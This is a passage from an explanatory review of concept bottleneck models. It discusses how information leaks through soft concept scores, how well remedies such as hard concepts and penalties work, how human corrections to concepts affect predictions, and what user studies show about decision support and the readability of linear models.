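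The ReLU removes the algebraic shortcut but does not prevent leakage, because the similarity scores that g learns to reproduce are linear mixtures of the vision-language model's image features. Even a perfect g would output mixtures of informative features labelled with meaningless names. Tapli and colleagues say that their models need further testing for leakage.

They also propose a check on the concept list before training. For each image, they take the 100 highest similarity scores, turn them into probabilities with a softmax and calculate the entropy. The entropy is low if a few concepts stand out, and is at most ln 100, or about 4.61. On ImageNet100, the average entropy was 3.66 for relevant concepts and 4.57 for random strings. The gap was much smaller on CUB, at 4.31 against 4.55. The check can expose a nonsensical list, but it can't show that g uses the right part of an image.

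### Finding leakage with a tree

Ragkousis and Parbhoo use decision trees to find where leakage enters a prediction. Their method has four steps:

1. Train g on the annotated concepts and calibrate its probabilities, so that predictions made with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Separately, fit a tree to the true zeros and ones.
2. Take the training cases in each leaf. Replace the concepts tested on the path to that leaf with g's probabilities, and keep the true values of the other concepts.
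3. Fit a new tree to those cases, with the same minimum leaf size as before. If it finds a useful split, attach it to the leaf.
4. Record the information gain of each split on a soft concept as leakage.

All the cases in a leaf have the same true values for the concepts on its path. If g's probability for one of those concepts can still separate the labels, it must contain information that the true value does not. Keeping the minimum leaf size the same ensures that the new split did not appear only because smaller groups were allowed. In the invented tree, the split of the 60 knees at a narrowing score of 0.8 is such a split, with the information gain of 0.125 bits calculated above.

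Information gain on training data is never negative, so the measure also counts chance patterns as leakage. A large minimum leaf size limits this, but for CUB the minimum was a single photograph.

The clearest figures come from a small test on the handwritten digits 6, 8 and 9, with length, thickness and width as the concepts. Three of the tree's 15 paths received soft splits. On one path, a soft split gained 0.230 bits and raised accuracy from 44.9% to 57.7%. Training the concept predictor g jointly put much more information about the digit into the concept scores, so a split on the same path gained 0.968 bits and raised accuracy to 80.7%.

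### Two woodpeckers and a kidney

On CUB, one leaf contained both red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers because the available concepts didn't distinguish them. The new tree separated them using g's probability for "solid breast pattern", predicting a red-bellied woodpecker below 70% and a red-headed one above.

Ragkousis and Parbhoo looked for a reason in photographs of both species. The red-headed woodpecker's breast is entirely white, while the red-bellied woodpecker's often shows orange dots, so g might reasonably give the red-bellied woodpecker a lower probability of having a solid breast pattern. If so, the split uses real visual evidence that the yes-or-no annotation left out. But they inferred this by eye, and g might instead have learned to associate an entirely red head with a solid breast, since the species also differ in how much of the head is red. The path through the tree would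 be the same either way.

They found less plausible splits in intensive-care records, where the task was to predict whether a patient would survive. The concepts were three levels of severity for each of six organ systems. (They call the database MIMIC-IV in the text but MIMIC-III in the main results tables.) The splits depended on the minimum leaf size:

| Minimum patients per leaf | Soft splits |
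|---|---|
| 150 | One: more than 80% confidence that kidney trouble is "moderate" favours survival |
| 70 | None: the tree uses the state of the heart and circulation instead |
| 50 | None |
| 30 | Two, including one in which more than 90% confidence in "severe" kidney trouble favours survival |

The split at 150 makes medical sense, since the alternative to moderate may be severe, but the split at 30 does not. Ragkousis and Parbhoo take such rules as a sign of noisy annotations. Doctors can question the rule because it is visible in the tree. Changing the leaf size can also make apparent leakage disappear, as it did at a leaf size of 70, where the tree could use another hard concept.

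### Does a more flexible label predictor exploit leakage more?

Ragkousis and Parbhoo also compared trees with the Entropy-Net, the neural label predictor that produces logical formulas, using 45 of CUB's 112 concepts.

| Label predictor | Concepts | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | Hard | 46.5% |
| Tree | Hard, with soft splits added to the leaves | 47.4% |
| Tree | Soft, sequential training | 55.6% |
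| Entropy-Net | Hard | 56.1% |
| Entropy-Net | Soft, sequential training | 65.2% |

The Entropy-Net's low-fidelity formulas scored only 42.4% when used alone to classify the birds. The tree's explanation was therefore more accurate than the Entropy-Net's, although its predictions were less accurate.

But the trees' perfect fidelity did not prevent leakage. The sequential tree was 9 percentage points more accurate than the hard tree, and much of that gain probably came from leakage. Some may also have come from fitting f to g's typical errors.

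The same comparison on all three datasets gives some idea of whether a flexible f benefits more from soft scores. The table shows the gain, in percentage points, from replacing hard concepts with sequential training.

| Dataset | Tree | Entropy-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| Birds | 9.1 | 9.2 |
| Intensive care | 1.4 | 0.7 |

The neural network gained clearly more only on the digits. These are single figures without error ranges, so they don't support a general rule.

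In theory, the form of f limits which codes it can use. Logistic regression can use the difference between the fur and tail scores. It couldn't use a code in which severe knees have spur scores near 0.60 and all others have scores near 0.55 or 0.65, but a tree or an additive model could. This limit offers some protection under sequential training, where g is already fixed. Under joint training, g can adapt its code to whatever f can use, and the interventions failed in Havasi and colleagues' bird models even though f was linear.

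Joint training also produced the largest gain in Ragkousis and Parbhoo's experiments. On the digits, the Entropy-Net's accuracy rose from 46.3% with hard concepts to 98.2%, while average concept accuracy fell from 89.9% to 83.4%. A tree that could use jointly trained scores only below the leaves of the hard tree still gained 36 points, reaching 83.2%. Because of that restriction, the difference between the two models doesn't isolate the effect of flexibility.

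### Where accuracy on the bird photographs comes from

On CUB, g can predict a concept without detecting it in the photograph, by recognising the species and outputting that species' majority-voted labels. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared the voted labels with the original marks for each photograph. The two agreed in about 82% of cases, and in 84% of those where the annotator was certain. A model that reproduced the original marks exactly would therefore score about 82% against the voted labels, but bottleneck models score about 95%. Some of the disagreement comes from careless marks, but some comes from body parts that are outside the picture, such as a leg, which a model can't detect either.

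Havasi and colleagues' results fit this explanation. If mistakes on different concepts were unrelated, only about 2% of photographs would have every concept predicted correctly, but in their independent and sequential models 46% to 48% did. The mistakes must have been concentrated in certain photographs, which would happen if g usually gets the whole list right by recognising the species.

Saralajew and colleagues then tested how well the concepts predict the species without g. They fitted logistic regression, a two-layer neural network and an ensemble of trees to the original marks for each photograph. The neural network did best, at 37.5%, and the other two were only slightly worse. The form of f therefore made little difference, and the 70% or more that bottleneck models achieve must depend on additional information. The 37.5% is a reference point rather than a ceiling, because each photograph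 had a single annotator and g may capture real gradations that a yes-or-no mark leaves out.

Havasi and colleagues, like Ragkousis and Parbhoo, call the full CUB concept set complete, while Saralajew and colleagues call it incomplete. They disagree because the voted concept lists identify every species, but the annotations on a single photograph often don't.

To find the source of the extra information, the researchers trained versions of g on concepts alone and varied how much of the photograph could influence each score. They then froze the scores and fitted a new linear layer to predict the species.

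| Largest area behind a score | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the photograph | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

None of these concept predictors was trained on species labels, so avoiding joint training does not keep species information out of the scores. Training the 33-pixel version on both tasks made the problem worse, raising species accuracy to 55.0% and lowering concept accuracy to 70.6%. The comparison is imperfect because the whole-image version used a different network and very small patches can't show a shape or a pattern.

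Even small patches didn't guarantee that g used the right part of the bird. In the 33-pixel version, each score could be traced to the patch that produced it. After training on the voted labels, this patch was close to the correct body part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The model was often predicting wings, tails and breasts from the head, which is the best clue to the species. Training on the marks for each photograph changed the figures to 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts. The woodpecker split might therefore depend on the head, although Ragkousis and Parbhoo used a different network and the audit doesn't test that case.

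A second test works for models that use the whole image. The researchers blurred the body part named by a concept and measured how far the concept's score fell. They applied this test to a Concept Embedding Model, which gives f a list of numbers for each concept instead of a single score. Blurring the body part lowered the concept's probability by an average of only 0.034, barely more than blurring a random area did. Yet the predicted species changed in 19% of the tests, so someone reading the probabilities would not have seen why.

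### Why training allows leakage

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the way g is trained. The concept loss rewards a score that predicts the concept but doesn't penalize other information in the score. Logits of 2.2 and 4.0 both correctly indicate narrowing, and the difference between them could encode anything. In the worst case, a score could encode the entire image and still predict its concept perfectly.

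They demonstrated this with Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated images of an object in a room. The label was the object's shape, and the concepts were other properties, such as its size, that say little about the shape. An ordinary bottleneck model predicted every concept correctly and identified the shape in 100% of images. Two variants that gave f only hard concepts identified it in 29.7%. Most of the ordinary model's information about the shape was therefore in the decimals of its scores for unrelated concepts, and its perfect concept accuracy did not reveal this.

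Their solution, the Minimal Concept Bottleneck Model, adds a penalty for excess information:

loss = label loss + β × concept loss + γ × Σⱼ (scoreⱼ − targetⱼ)²

For a yes-or-no concept, the target is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The penalty pulls the logits of 2.2 and 4.0 towards 3, which shrinks the difference that could carry a code. Training also adds random noise to the scores, so small remaining differences are hard for f to use.

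To test the penalty, Almudévar and colleagues withheld some attributes and measured how much information the scores contained about them beyond what the concepts provided. The table gives this information as a share of the original uncertainty about those attributes.

| Dataset | Revealed, ordinary model | Revealed, strongest penalty | Label accuracy, ordinary | Label accuracy, strongest penalty |
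|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |

The penalty removed all the leakage on the artificial scenes but little on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The measure can also miss leakage of the label. With the weakest penalty on Shapes3D, measured leakage about the withheld attributes (the floor and wall colours) was only 2.5%, but the model still identified the shape every time.

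The penalty ties each score to its annotation, so on CUB, a g that recognises the species and outputs its voted list satisfies the penalty perfectly. If the annotations depend only on the species, no penalty of this kind can make g use the part of the image showing the breast.

### Weighing the other remedies

Hard concepts, which convert each concept score to 0 or 1, remove any extra information encoded in the decimals. Almudévar and colleagues report that hard models had no consistent advantage in removing unrelated information, but they measured the scores before the conversion. The hard models' low accuracy on Shapes3D shows that the conversion did block that information from reaching the label predictor f.

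The usual objection to hard concepts is their accuracy. Havasi and colleagues attribute part of the loss to predicting each concept separately. Fur and scales rarely occur together, for example, but separate predictions can include both. Their autoregressive concept predictor goes through the concepts in order and uses the earlier ones to predict the next. On CUB, this nearly closed the gap in species accuracy:

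| Model | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, sequential | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Soft, joint (λ = 0.1) | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The soft models had a linear f and the hard ones a two-layer network, so part of the difference may come from f. The audit also gives reason to doubt that hard concepts solve the problem on CUB. A new linear layer recovered the species for 69.0% of photographs from a joint model's soft scores and for 68.5% from the hard versions. When g produces the whole concept list for a species, the hard scores identify the species about as well as the soft ones.

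Irrelevant hard concepts can leak information too. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2021 experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues in which adding meaningless hard concepts improved accuracy. Eight yes-or-no values have 256 combinations, enough in principle to give each of the 200 bird species its own code.

Sun and colleagues replace the trained f with a fixed table of zeros and ones that lists which concepts belong to each label. A label's score is the sum of the probabilities of its concepts, so two labels with identical lists always get the same score, however much information the probabilities contain. But they still use the label to train g. Suppose the lists for "dog" and "wolf" differ only in "collar". Training could then raise the collar score for every dog, whether or not it wears one. The table would still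 be readable, but the collar score would indicate whether the animal is a dog, not whether it wears a collar.

Independent training stops f from learning a code, because f is trained only on true annotations. For a tree with the usual thresholds of 0.5, independent training has the same effect as using hard concepts. In Ragkousis and Parbhoo's experiments, the hard and independent trees had identical accuracy on all three datasets. Neither approach affects which part of the image g uses.

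A better list of concepts reduces the incentive to leak. Havasi and colleagues measure how complete a list is with the score

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

C is the information that the concepts provide about the label, divided by the information that the concepts and the input provide together. In the invented data, narrowing and spurs provide 0.40 bits. If they and the X-ray together provided 0.60 bits, C would be 0.67, and a third of the useful information would be missing from the concepts. In practice, the denominator has to be estimated with a trained model, so the estimate of C is only as good as that model. When Ragkousis and Parbhoo added more groups of concepts to their CUB model, their trees detected less total leakage.

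Saralajew and colleagues agree with a 2026 argument by Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga that a model missing important concepts may need some leakage to be accurate, and that this may be acceptable if the leakage is confined to known places. Trees with soft splits only in their lower branches can confine it this way. An ornithologist could look at the photographs and decide to keep the 70% threshold for woodpeckers, and a doctor could delete the rule that treats severe kidney trouble as a good sign.

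## What can people do with each model?

A doctor can delete an implausible rule from a decision tree. More often, the rule is sound but the concept predictor g got a finding wrong. The doctor can then correct the finding and recompute the label, which researchers call an intervention. This works with any label predictor f, even an opaque one, but the form of f determines how much a correction changes the prediction, and therefore which findings are worth checking.

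### Correcting one finding

In the invented example, g gave one patient's knee a probability of 0.9 for narrowing, 0.3 for a spur and 0.6 for calcification. Suppose a radiologist sees a spur on the X-ray and changes 0.3 to 1. In the logistic regression, the spur's contribution rises from 0.6 to 2, which raises the probability of severe arthritis from 0.71 to 0.91. In the additive model, the contribution rises from 0.1 to 2 and the probability from 0.60 to 0.91. In the tree, the patient moves to the neighbouring leaf, and the prediction changes from "not severe" to "severe".

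The table shows every correction the radiologist could make to a single finding. For the tree, it gives the share of severe cases in the leaf.

| Correction | Logistic regression | Additive model | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.60 | 40%, not severe |
| Spur present | 0.91 | 0.91 | 95%, severe |
| Spur absent | 0.57 | 0.57 | 40%, not severe |
| Calcification present | 0.79 | 0.71 | 40%, not severe |
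| Calcification absent | 0.57 | 0.48 | 40%, not severe |
| Narrowing present | 0.77 | 0.65 | 40%, not severe |
| Narrowing absent | 0.14 | 0.08 | 8%, not severe |

Every correction changes the output of the logistic regression and the additive model, but a correction changes the tree's output only if it crosses a threshold on the patient's path. Correcting calcification has no effect on the tree because the tree never tests it, and confirming the narrowing has no effect because its value of 0.9 was already above the threshold of 0.5.

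Corrections also combine differently. In the logistic regression, finding a spur adds 1.4 to the logit and finding calcification adds 0.4, so finding both adds 1.8, whatever the narrowing score. In the tree, the effect of one correction can depend on another. If the radiologist first rules out narrowing, the path ends there and finding a spur no longer changes the prediction.

### Which finding to check first

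A radiologist with time for only one check should choose a finding that could change the prediction. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, call the probability that a check changes the prediction its responsiveness. If g's probabilities are accurate and each model predicts "severe" above 50%, the responsiveness for the invented patient is as follows:

| Finding checked | Logistic regression | Additive model | Tree |
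|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowing | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Spur | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Calcification | 0% | 40% | 0% |

A patient with the same scores should get a different check under each model. The weights alone are a poor guide to which findings to check. In the logistic regression, a spur has twice the weight of calcification, but neither finding can change the label by itself. Checking both could change it, because the total falls below zero if both are absent. The probability that both are absent is 0.7 × 0.4 = 28% if the findings are independent.

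In their experiments, Skirzyński and colleagues correct a case only if its responsiveness exceeds 20%. Under this rule and a limit of one check, the radiologist would accept the logistic regression's prediction without a check. Responsiveness counts only changes of label, so it does not include a spur check that could raise the additive model's probability from 0.60 to 0.91, although that increase might matter for treatment.

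### Corrections on the logit scale

If f takes probabilities, the radiologist can enter 0 or 1. If it takes logits, certainty would require an infinite value. So for the bird model, Koh and colleagues replaced a concept's logit with the 95th percentile of its values in the training data if the concept was present, and with the 5th percentile if it was absent.

Shen and colleagues point out that this can make a prediction worse even when the person agrees with g. Suppose the 95th percentile for narrowing is 1.8 and the invented patient has a logit of 2.2. A radiologist who confirms the narrowing adds no new finding but lowers its value by 0.4. With a weight of 3, the total falls by 1.2.

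Entering "present" for a rare concept may leave its score close to undecided. The rarest bird attributes in the data occur in ten of the 200 species, or about 5% of photographs, so the 95th percentile of their scores lies near the boundary between birds with the attribute and birds without it.

A single tree largely avoids these difficulties because any value on the correct side of a threshold has the same effect. Using probabilities as the inputs to f also helps. When Koh and colleagues did this in their jointly trained bird model, corrections worked better, although the model made more errors before any correction.

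### What corrections achieved on knees and birds

Koh and colleagues replaced the model's predicted concept values with the true values from the annotations, to simulate corrections by a person who never makes mistakes. On the knee X-rays, they corrected the concepts in a fixed order they had chosen using separate data. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on the 0-to-3 severity scale.

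A single radiologist annotated most of the findings, whereas the severity grade was a consensus reading. Koh and colleagues saw this as a hint that one radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone. But no radiologist took part, and they called for more careful human studies.

The training method affected how much corrections helped. The independent model had slightly higher error than the others before any corrections, but the lowest error once all ten findings were correct, because its label predictor f had been trained on the findings' true values. In a joint model trained with very little weight on the concepts, corrections slightly increased the error, probably because they removed leaked information.

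Correcting concepts helped the knee model less when f was a linear layer than when it was the three-layer network. Koh and colleagues did not establish why. Errors in g may have hidden the limits of the linear layer, as they partly do for the invented tree that tests only narrowing. Correcting the concepts would then reveal those limits.

On the bird photographs, the simulated person gave one answer for each group of related concepts. Stating the wing colour, for example, set all the wing-colour concepts at once. The answers came in random order and covered only body parts visible in the photograph. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after the simulated person had corrected several groups.

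These results are optimistic, as Koh and colleagues acknowledge, because each correction supplied the majority-voted value for the species rather than what an observer would see on that particular bird. Each correction therefore also gave f information about the species that a real birdwatcher might not have.

### A sum of small trees that suggests what to check

Random order wastes a person's time, and a fixed order treats every case alike. Shen and colleagues designed a method that picks the concepts separately for each case. They start from a trained concept bottleneck model, the teacher, and build a more readable copy of its label predictor:

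1. Convert the predicted concepts to zeros and ones. For the birds, a positive logit becomes 1 and any other becomes 0.
2. Run the teacher's label predictor and record its output for every label.
3. Fit a sum of small trees that reproduces those outputs from the binary concepts. In the final models, no tree is deeper than three tests.

The method is called FIGS-BD, after the algorithm that grows the trees (Fast Interpretable Greedy-Tree Sums) and the "binary distillation" of the teacher. It was tested on four datasets. TravelingBirds is a version of CUB in which each species has one kind of background in the training photographs and another in the test photographs. AGNews contains news articles on four topics, and CEBaB contains restaurant reviews with ratings. The score for CEBaB is R², the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions account for.

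| Dataset | Teacher's label predictor | Teacher | Sum of trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Linear layer | 79.8% | 75.9% |
| TravelingBirds | Linear layer | 51.8% | 47.9% |
| AGNews | Transformer | 89.6% | 88.8% |
| CEBaB | Transformer | 0.868 | 0.871 |

The sums of trees did about as well as XGBoost, a much larger tree ensemble fitted to the same outputs. On the text datasets, they replaced an opaque transformer with almost no loss of accuracy. The difference on AGNews was two of the 250 test articles.

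The gain in readability is less obvious for the birds, where the teacher was already linear. The copy has 30 trees, with 200 splits and 230 leaves in total. Each leaf holds a number for every species, which makes 46,000 numbers to read, compared with 22,400 weights in a linear layer. Explaining the prediction for one photograph means following one short path through each tree and adding up the results. The news model is smaller, with about 200 leaves and four numbers in each.

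Two models can both be right 89% of the time and still disagree about many articles, so similar accuracy also doesn't establish fidelity. Anyone who uses the trees to explain the transformer's predictions needs to know their fidelity, meaning how often the two agree. This isn't necessary if the trees replace the transformer.

To suggest concepts for a person to check, the method follows the photograph's path through every tree. The leaf at the end of each path adds an amount to each species' score. Shen and colleagues rank the trees by how much these amounts vary between species. A leaf that adds the same amount to every score cannot change which species comes first, so its tree ranks last. The person checks the concepts on the top-ranked path, at most three, and then moves to the next path.

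The trees' suggestions were compared with a random choice and with a ranking of concepts by how much the product of linear-layer weight and concept score varied between species. When each method's suggestions were applied to the same linear model, those from the trees improved its accuracy the most, and by a wide margin over the linear ranking.

A second comparison used each label predictor's own suggestions. The sum of trees started about four percentage points behind the linear layer on both bird datasets, but overtook it after three sets of concepts on CUB and after one on TravelingBirds. On TravelingBirds, it did as well with seven sets as the linear layer did with 30.

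This second comparison changes several things. The trees took binary values, so a correction switched a concept on or off, while the linear layer took logits, which a correction set to the 5th or 95th percentile. Shen and colleagues credit both the binary edits and the better suggestions. The first comparison gives clearer evidence of the suggestions' effect because f and the type of edit stayed the same.

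For the news articles and reviews, three doctoral students annotated a small set of texts that the linear model had misclassified. The researchers then counted how many corrections it took to reach the right label. Following the trees' suggestions took the fewest corrections and left the fewest texts uncorrected. In one review, the diner praised everything except the loud music and gave four stars, but the model predicted five. Only the trees pointed to the faulty concept, "customer expectations", which the review did not mention, and correcting it fixed the rating. Because the test included only misclassified texts, it doesn't show how often corrections would make a correct prediction wrong.

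The linear ranking did worse than random choice on these texts, possibly because a product of weight and score is large where the score is far from zero, which is usually where g's prediction is most certain. In the invented logistic regression with logits as inputs, the absolute values of the products are 6.6 for narrowing, 1.7 for the spur and 0.4 for calcification. The radiologist would therefore check calcification last, although g's prediction for it is the least certain. The tree ranking cannot favour uncertain concepts, because converting the concepts to zeros and ones removes the difference between a probability of 0.51 and one of 0.99. Responsiveness accounts for both the uncertainty of g's predictions and the sensitivity of f.

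### When a correct value does not help

With real datasets, people can rarely tell why a correction fails, because nobody knows the true rule that links concepts to the label. Skirzyński and colleagues therefore created artificial tasks with known rules. In one task, a model sorts pictures of fictional robots into two types. The type depends on a weighted sum of body features, such as a round head or pointed feet, and having knees counts slightly against one of the types. The pictures are so small that g can only guess whether a robot has knees.

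An opaque network reached 88% accuracy on this task. The table compares three sources of corrections for a standard concept bottleneck model with the seven relevant concepts.

| Source of corrections | None | At most one concept per robot | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 84.5% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Simulated expert, right 80% of the time | 84.5% | 88.6% | 86.0% |
| Language model, right about 80% of the time | 84.5% | 83.9% | 83.6% |

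One well-chosen correction gave nearly all the possible benefit. With a fallible expert, further corrections reduced accuracy, presumably because g was already more reliable than the expert on the easier concepts. The language model was about as accurate as the expert overall, but its answers about knees were no better than guesses, and that was where g's predictions most needed correction. Swapping the two sets of answers about knees also swapped the gains.

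People can restrict a readable f to match what they know, for example by forbidding a negative weight, but a restriction that looks sensible can make corrections much less useful. In the same task, Skirzyński and colleagues forbade a negative weight for knees, as a practitioner plausibly might, since both types of robot have knees and g cannot detect them. The true weight is negative, so the restriction set f's weight to zero. This raised accuracy in use before any corrections, because f no longer relied on random guesses about knees. But correcting every concept then added only 1 or 2 percentage points, compared with about 8 without the restriction, and the unrestricted model ended up more accurate.

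Sequential training can unintentionally have a similar effect, because it tends to give badly detected concepts small weights, so correcting them later has little effect on the predicted label. This may partly explain why Koh and colleagues' independent model gained more from corrections. If people will check the concepts, f should keep its weights on those that g predicts poorly.

Corrections also can't make up for a concept that is missing from the list. In another version of the robot task, the concepts described only six of ten foot shapes. Even when every concept was correct, the model correctly classified 77% of robots with the other four foot shapes, compared with 92% of the remaining robots.

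Correct concept values did not always settle the prediction in a task on checking completed Sudoku grids. There are 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, and a grid is valid only if all 27 are correct. The models passed uncertain grids to a person to keep 99% accuracy on the rest. For three of the four kinds of model, between 38% and 49% of the grids passed on remained undecided even when the researchers supplied every true concept value. Most of the uncertainty was about grids with only a few violations.

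A logistic regression can represent the rule that all 27 concepts must hold, but it needs large weights to separate valid grids from nearly valid ones with high confidence. To give a valid grid a 99% probability of being valid, the logit must be 4.6. To give a grid with one violation a 1% probability, it must be −4.6. A single concept has to account for the whole difference, so every weight must be 9.2. A penalty on large weights, or a shortage of nearly valid grids in the training data, will keep the weights smaller and make the predictions for such grids uncertain. A decision tree needs only 28 leaves for this rule, and it classifies a grid as invalid at the first violation on the path.

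People who already know the rule can also write f themselves. When Skirzyński and colleagues used the Sudoku rule directly, wrong labels in the training data had no effect on f. With 30% of the labels wrong, a learned f lost about five percentage points of accuracy and an opaque network lost about 20.

### Do people decide better with concepts?

In simulations, someone always corrects the wrong concept values. Real users may not notice an error, may change a correct value or may skip the concepts. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 705 people recruited online classified ten items each. One experiment used legitimate and fraudulent emails, with concepts such as "time pressure". The other used photographs of two sparrow species, with concepts such as "striped chest".

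In both experiments, f was a logistic regression on six concepts. Bogani and colleagues kept the number low to avoid overloading people. They randomly assigned participants to one of four kinds of support. The model was right on eight of the ten items.

| Support | Emails, correct | Sparrows, correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label | 81% | 79% |
| Predicted label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
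| Predicted label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

On the emails, participants did better with any of the three kinds of support than with none, and there was no significant overall difference between the three. Concepts helped when the model was wrong. Participants who could see but not edit them classified 68% of those emails correctly, compared with 55% for participants who saw only the label. On the sparrows, only support with concepts was significantly better than none, but neither version with concepts was significantly better than the label alone. The best groups were right 83% of the time, slightly more often than the model, which was right 80% of the time.

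Participants who could edit concepts mostly changed the right ones:

| Behaviour | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a wrongly detected concept | 22% | 33% |
| Changed a correctly detected concept | 9% | 5% |
| Correct answers on items with edits | 82% | 88% |
| Correct answers on items without edits | 83% | 79% |

They still left most of the wrong values unchanged, and about a third never edited anything. Without those who never edited, accuracy on the sparrows rose to 86%, a barely significant improvement over the label alone (p = 0.049). This is weaker evidence than the randomized comparison, since people who choose to edit may also be more careful. Bogani and colleagues reply that excluding non-editors made no difference on the emails. That doesn't rule out a difference in care, because care may help more when the concept is a striped chest than when it is an "operational tone".

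They conclude that concepts help most when the task feels hard, the concepts are easy to recognise and people use them. Compared with people who saw only the label, those who edited concepts also rated the model lower on whether it could outperform a novice. Their lower ratings may be reasonable, since the model was wrong in a fifth of the cases.

Participants did not read the label predictor f, although it was readable. The interface showed them coloured boxes for the detected and undetected concepts. To find out how much a striped chest affected the prediction, they had to change its box and see how the prediction responded. The study therefore tests the bottleneck and the ability to edit it, and gives no reason to prefer logistic regression to an additive model or a tree.

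The design of the controls may also matter. Bogani and colleagues criticise a 2025 study by Furby and colleagues in which people adjusted yes-or-no concepts with continuous sliders during a game of Blackjack. They suspect the intermediate values were hard to interpret. For a tree with thresholds of 0.5, an on-off switch for each concept is enough.

### What happens when people see the weights

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) directly tested how readable a linear model is. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear regression. The model predicted price from ordinary apartment features, not from the output of a neural network, so the experiments isolate what people do with the second stage of a concept bottleneck model.

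The main design varied whether the model used two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, and whether it showed its weights or was a black box. Everyone saw the same apartments, with all eight features listed, and the same predicted prices. Any difference in behaviour must therefore have come from how the researchers presented the model.

Participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. The last two apartments were unusual in having more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. The researchers measured three things:

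- **Predicting the model's output.** People did this best with two visible weights.
- **Following good predictions.** Visible weights and fewer features made no significant difference, even though people would have been more accurate if they had followed the model more closely.
- **Correcting bad predictions.** People who saw the weights were less likely to correct the prices of the two unusual apartments.

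A second experiment with lower prices gave much the same results. The researchers suspected that the weights distracted people from the odd combination of rooms, and two further experiments fit this explanation. When participants made their own estimate before seeing the model, those who could see the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. In a clinic, a radiologist could likewise read the X-ray before seeing the model's sum, and the software could flag rare combinations of findings.

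In an unplanned analysis, people shown all eight weights were the least accurate group at both predicting the model's output and estimating prices. They did worse than people shown no weights. A limit of about ten terms therefore seems optimistic for ordinary users in a hurry. However, the apartment sums were harder than sums over hard concepts, because a floor area has to be multiplied by its weight, while a yes-or-no concept adds either its weight or nothing. An expert approving a medical model would also take more time than someone pricing 12 apartments online.

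Neither of these studies showed anyone a shape function or a decision tree. A tree's path should be easier to follow than eight products because it requires no arithmetic, whereas readers of an additive model must look up a value on each curve before adding. But predicting a model's output is not the only skill that matters, and in the apartment experiments, being better at it did not mean being better at noticing mistakes. A tree could also make mistakes hard to notice. The invented patient's path includes only narrowing and the spur, so nothing on it would prompt a radiologist to look at the calcification.
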